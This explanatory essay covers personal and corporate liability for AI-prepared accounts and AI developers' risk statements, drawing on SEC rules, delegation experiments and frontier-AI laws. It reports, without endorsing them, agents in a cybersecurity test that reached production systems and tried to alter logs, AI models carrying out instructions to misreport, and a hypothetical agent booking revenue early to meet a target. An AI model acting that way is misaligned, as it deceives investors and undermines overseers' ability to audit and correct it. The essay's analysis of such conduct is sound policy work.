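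The company could also run an honest agent repeatedly and keep the answer it liked. Suppose the agent's estimates vary slightly, and one run in ten puts bad debts at 4% or less. If the finance chief runs it 20 times, the chance of getting at least one such estimate is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. He could then file that estimate and truthfully say that the agent produced it. A log of the final run would look normal, so the company would have to keep a record of every run, including its instructions and data.

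The record would also have to be out of the agent's reach. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* kept its record of every action outside the isolated environment where the agents worked. The study contrasts this with a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test reached production systems. Some tried to alter local logs, although these were not the authoritative record.

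Even a complete log may not show why an agent chose 4%. *Beyond fabrication* cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. Auditors would learn more by running the agent again with different profit targets and checking whether its estimate changed. To do this, they would need the same version of the model, with its original instructions and data, possibly years after the company had replaced it.

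If many companies used the same model, its faults would also spread further than one officer's dishonesty. A tendency to underestimate bad debts could affect the accounts of 500 companies in the same quarter, and comparing one company with its competitors would not reveal it. But once somebody found the fault, the developer could correct it at all 500 companies at once, which prosecuting a finance chief could not do.

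## Choosing which people answer for an AI system's reports

An AI agent has no salary, liberty or reputation to lose, so personal liability can make its reports more honest only by changing what people do. Liability could fall on any of the officer who certifies the report, the manager who deployed the agent, the developer of the AI model, and the company. The threat of liability is useful against a party that could have known about a false figure, could have prevented it, and would bear some of the loss.

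### Ten licences booked too early

Suppose a software company makes a profit of $98 million in the March quarter, and investors expect $100 million. An accounting manager has put an AI agent in charge of recording sales. She gave it the customer contracts and the sales target, and told it to record all the revenue that the contracts supported. In the last week of March, ten customers each sign a $200,000 licence that starts in April. US accounting rules don't let a company count licence revenue before the customer can use the software, but the agent records all ten sales in March. Extra licences cost almost nothing to supply, so reported profit rises to $100 million. The finance chief knows nothing about the ten licences and signs the quarterly report.

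The manager was in the best position to know. She wrote the agent's instructions, could read its log, and could have tested the agent on contracts that start in a later quarter. She could also have made it ask for approval before recording large sales late in the quarter. But the law doesn't require her to certify anything, and she probably has little to lose except her job.

The finance chief could have found the error with a small check of the right entries. Suppose the agent made 5,000 entries that quarter and ten were false, all among the 200 made in the last week. If his staff checked 100 of the 5,000 at random, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one false entry. If they instead checked 100 of the last week's 200 at random, the chance would exceed 99.9%. The finance chief can order such a check, and he could lose his job and part of his bonus over a restatement.

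The developer may know that its model tends to chase targets, and could retrain it or warn customers, but it never sees these contracts. Investors would also struggle to recover damages from the developer. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5, and the software company has that authority over its own report. The software company could sue the developer for supplying a faulty product if their contract allows it.

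The company can pay for better controls, and it has broken the law by filing an inaccurate report, whatever anyone intended. But its shareholders would bear any fine, so the best targets for personal liability are the chief financial officer, who can order checks and has more to lose, and the manager, who knows more about the AI agent.

### The same error under three standards

Under a knowledge standard, such as the one for the criminal certificate, nobody is liable, because neither the finance chief nor the manager knew about the early entries and the developer had never heard of the ten customers. If an accountant had recorded the licences early to reach the target, he would have known, and prosecutors could have offered him a deal to testify about anyone above him. Prosecutors built the cases against Bernard Ebbers and Richard Scrushy on such witnesses. When an AI agent makes the entry,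 there may be no guilty person to offer a deal to, so this standard leaves the widest gap in liability.

It also gives the finance chief a reason not to check. If his staff find the ten licences and he signs anyway, he risks prison, but he is safe if nobody looks. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not help prosecutors unless he already strongly suspected the figures were wrong. The gap narrows once somebody discovers the error, because if he hears about it in May and lets the agent do the same thing in June, he does so knowingly.

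Under a negligence standard, executives are liable for errors that a careful person would have caught. Sales recorded just before a quarter ends are a well-known source of misstatements, so a finance chief who had nobody check them would be hard to defend. The manager might also be liable under SEC Rule 13b2-1, which forbids anyone to falsify a company's accounting records "directly or indirectly", or to cause them to be falsified, and does not require scienter. The SEC could argue that the manager caused the false entries by leaving an untested agent unsupervised.

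Under Rule 10D-1, if the company restates its profit, the finance chief must repay the part of his bonus that depended on the profit target, say $400,000, regardless of fault or what he knew. The SEC might not be able to use the harsher clawback in Section 304, because it requires the restatement to result from misconduct. If no human did anything else wrong, the SEC would have to argue that careless supervision was misconduct.

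| | Knowledge | Negligence | No-fault recovery of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | Not liable | Liable if a careful officer would have checked | Repays $400,000 |
| Accounting manager | Not liable | Possibly liable for causing false records | Repays nothing unless she is an executive officer |
| Developer | Not liable | Possibly liable to the company, depending on their contract | Repays nothing |
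| Company | Not liable for fraud | Liable for the inaccurate report even without negligence | Receives the $400,000 |

Liability for negligence is the most useful of the three here because it gives both people a reason to test the agent. Its main disadvantage is that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough. An officer who fears being second-guessed might record doubtful sales too late, or might check every entry by hand and lose the benefit of using an agent.

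### Asking a machine to cheat without saying so

A finance chief who wanted the extra $2 million could try to get it by giving an AI agent a suitable goal and asking no questions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on whether people use machines this way.

In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program.

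| How participants reported | Share who were honest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

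The 15% figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Someone who left the dial in the middle may not have thought of it as lying. The main result still held when they compared the reported numbers instead. The sums were tiny and nobody faced a penalty, so the experiments measured people's reluctance to lie rather than their fear of being caught.

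Laws that depend on knowledge are harder to apply when a manager gives an AI agent a goal instead of a rule. A manager who writes the rule "if the customer signs in March, record the sale in March" leaves much more evidence of what she wanted than one who tells an agent to maximise revenue. In the experiment, the instructions that led to the most cheating would also give a prosecutor the least evidence.

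Companies now usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues tested this kind of instruction in a third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI model. Participants described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A fourth study repeated the test with a tax game, in which players declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Across the two games, however, AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, although they were paid to comply.

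In the tax game, people asked for slightly more dishonesty from AI agents than from human agents. On average, they wanted AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85%.

The models in these studies, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now several generations old, so their rates of obedience are a poor guide to how often current models obey. The findings about people should remain valid for longer. But human employees may be less of a safeguard than the experiments suggest, because volunteers who refused gave up only a small payment. At WorldCom, accounting staff who could have lost their jobs for refusing made entries they suspected were false.

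Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty and fairness did much less to restrain the three newer models. If accounting agents behave similarly, the company's code of ethics will help less than an instruction never to record a licence before its start date. The accounting manager is the person most likely to write that instruction, which is another reason to make her responsible for it.

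People can also get dishonest reports by choosing an agent that already produces them. In a supplementary study, participants saw a sample of each agent's past reports and preferred dishonest agents. They were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A finance chief could choose a model in the same way. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, but only if the company records the instructions and the agents it rejected.

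### Guidance for officers who certify AI-prepared accounts

The SEC has given officers little help in deciding what a careful person would check. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the agency, told a conference in June 2026 that detailed rules would be hard to write because the tools differ so much and change so quickly. According to Ho, in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, he pointed companies to existing guidance on internal controls and said his office might publish reminders within months. He also listed questions that his colleagues were asking:

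- Do managers know which of their outside suppliers use AI, and what assurance do those suppliers give about it?
- What controls make the data that goes into the system reliable?
- How often do managers update their assessment of the risks, now that employees at every level can build their own AI tools?

These questions are not binding, but an officer who never asked them would find it harder to show that he had been careful. The last question matters for the ten licences. Only a few people could change a traditional accounting system, so a finance chief could find out who had altered it. With AI agents, he may not know that one built by somebody in the sales department is supplying figures to the accounts.

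The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights distinguishes AI that summarises papers for a board meeting from AI that proposes accounting entries. A person still makes the decision in the first case, but in the second the output becomes part of the record that the officer attests to. Most companies nevertheless set up both the same way. The article also cites March 2026 research by the insurance broker WTW, which described a growing gap between how companies govern AI and what officers certify under Section 302.

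Audit regulators have said more about auditors' own use of AI. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, for example, published guidance in June 2025 on how auditors should document the AI tools they use. The guidance may improve audits, but it does not cover what a finance chief should check before signing.

Companies could fill part of the gap by extending sub-certification to AI agents. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) describes the practice as central to complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The accounting manager could state which entries the agent may make without approval, which tests it passed, and what has changed since the last quarter. Her statement would make any negligence on her part easier to show.

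### False statements by AI developers

AI developers also publish reports about the dangers of their own systems, and the law treats those reports very differently from company accounts. The main rules in California come from the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

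The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement can still break the law, so the standard is closer to negligence than to knowledge.

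New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent ban on misleading the public about these risks, but the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

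| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Public and private statements about catastrophic risk | Statements about catastrophic risk | Replies to the Commission's requests for information |
| Who pays | Large developers | The developer | The provider of the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
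| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Must an officer certify the statement? | No | No | No |

None of the three laws makes an executive personally liable for a company's false statement. An individual would be liable only if he were the developer or provider, which is unlikely because these models cost so much to train. California's ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the act sets no penalty for them if they break it.

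Legislators in both states weakened the penalties. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. New York cut both of its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue, and the shareholders pay it rather than the executive who approved the statement.

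SB 53 could make it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers or violations anonymously. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom an employee has accused. If an executive received such a warning and then approved a reassuring statement, he would face no penalty under SB 53, but investors or the SEC could use the warning as evidence against him if they sued for fraud.

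### Personal liability for a share registration filing

Executives of AI companies face much more personal liability when their companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that day that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion.

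A registration statement describes the business and its risks as well as its accounts, and Anthropic's covered a threshold in its safety policy. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe, or expect, that AI will help to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. That means as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing:

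- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and stated that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

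Companies are supposed to amend a registration statement as their assessments change, so these revisions are not a sign of wrongdoing. They are useful here because they put a judgement about AI capabilities into a document that people must sign.

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company, its chief executive, its finance chief, its controller or chief accountant, and a majority of its directors to sign the registration statement for a securities offering. If the statement contains a materially false or misleading claim when it takes effect, Section 11 lets investors sue everyone who signed it, all the directors, and the banks that underwrote the offering. Investors do not have to prove that the defendants acted knowingly or recklessly, and they usually don't have to show that they read the statement.

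The company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was innocent. An individual who signed the document can escape liability for most of it by proving that he investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. This is a negligence standard, but the signer has the burden of proof. For sections that an expert has vouched for, such as accounts certified by an auditor, he only has to show that he had no reasonable grounds to doubt them.

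The leading case on this defence is *Escott v. BarChris* (1968). One director had joined the board of a company that built bowling alleys about a month before it sold bonds to the public, and had relied on what the other directors told him. The federal trial court held him liable because he had not checked the parts of the offering document that no expert had covered. A new director of an AI company who signed a statement about capability thresholds without asking how the company had reached its conclusion could be in a similar position if the statement proved false.

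Suppose an AI company sells 100 million shares at $50, and its registration statement misdescribes the results of a safety test. The shares have fallen to $40 by the time investors sue. Damages could reach $10 a share, or $1 billion if all the original buyers still hold their shares. If the defendants prove that half the fall had other causes, the maximum drops to $500 million. An officer who signed the statement can be liable for the whole amount, while an outside director who did not know of the error normally owes only a portion based on their responsibility. The company and its insurers would probably pay. WorldCom's former directors, however, paid about $25 million themselves in a case that included Section 11 claims over bond offerings.

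A judgement about future models is harder to prove false than a test result. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be unlawful if the speaker did not believe it, or if the document was misleading because it left out facts about the opinion's basis. Outsiders may struggle to find the omitted facts. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing did not name the future models the company had in mind, and that some of the company's forecasts remain unpublished. The company said it redacted parts of a related assessment to protect information that could accelerate other developers.

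Liability also depends on where a company makes its statement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a published report on the model's abilities and risks) is dated the day before the 10 November amendment. In it, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both documents can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's expected progress. But only the registration statement exposes its signatories to Section 11. If a large developer's system card were misleading, California could seek a penalty from the company, while investors suing an executive over it would generally have to prove scienter.

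Section 11 also protects only people who bought the shares covered by the filing. Someone harmed by a dangerous model could not sue under it, and it does not cover later reports. The officers' certificates on later quarterly and annual reports would cover a statement about AI capabilities made in those reports, but not the same statement on the company's website.

### Proposals to certify AI safety reports

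California came closest to closing this gap when its legislature considered *SB1047* (2024). An early version of the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to have their chief technology officer, or someone more senior, certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied with it. Developers could qualify for an exemption by determining that a model was safe. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but only if the person knows the statement is false.

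Some investors and founders objected that the bill could send developers to prison. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that honest mistakes were not perjury. Legislators still replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53, which became law a year later, does not require a certificate.

The best argument for certification is that it would give one executive a reason to ask questions before the report comes out. A safety report may combine work from many teams, each of which can assume that another team checked the conclusions. A chief technology officer who had to sign would probably want written assurances from the people who ran the tests, and a refusal to sign would warn the board. Similarly, New York's financial regulator already requires the top executive and the head of information security at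 many banks and insurers to sign an annual statement, either certifying that the company materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules or admitting that it did not.

The evidence does not clearly show that certification made company accounts more accurate, which is one argument against extending it to AI safety reports. Accounts also have detailed rules, independent audits and formal restatements, and AI safety reports have no comparable system. Investigators can compare the revenue a finance chief certifies with the company's contracts, but if a technology chief certifies that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and none happens, nobody can tell whether the estimate was right.

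Officers might also respond by making reports vaguer. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework, so a company could reduce its officers' risk in certifying reports by promising less. The threat of perjury could also drive away cautious people, as personal liability did among India's independent directors, and leave the job to someone more willing to sign. Under a knowledge standard, an executive who relied on AI agents to run and summarise the tests might escape liability because they never learned that the summary was wrong.

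A narrower certificate would avoid some of these objections. The officer could certify facts that somebody else can check, such as which tests the company ran, whether the report includes all the results, and whether the company has reported every serious incident it knows about, without having to certify that the model is safe. If civil liability applied to negligence, he would have reason to check an AI agent's summary against the original results. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so investigators could compare them with the certificate. But the officer could still avoid an awkward result by not running the test, so somebody outside the company would have to decide which tests it must run.
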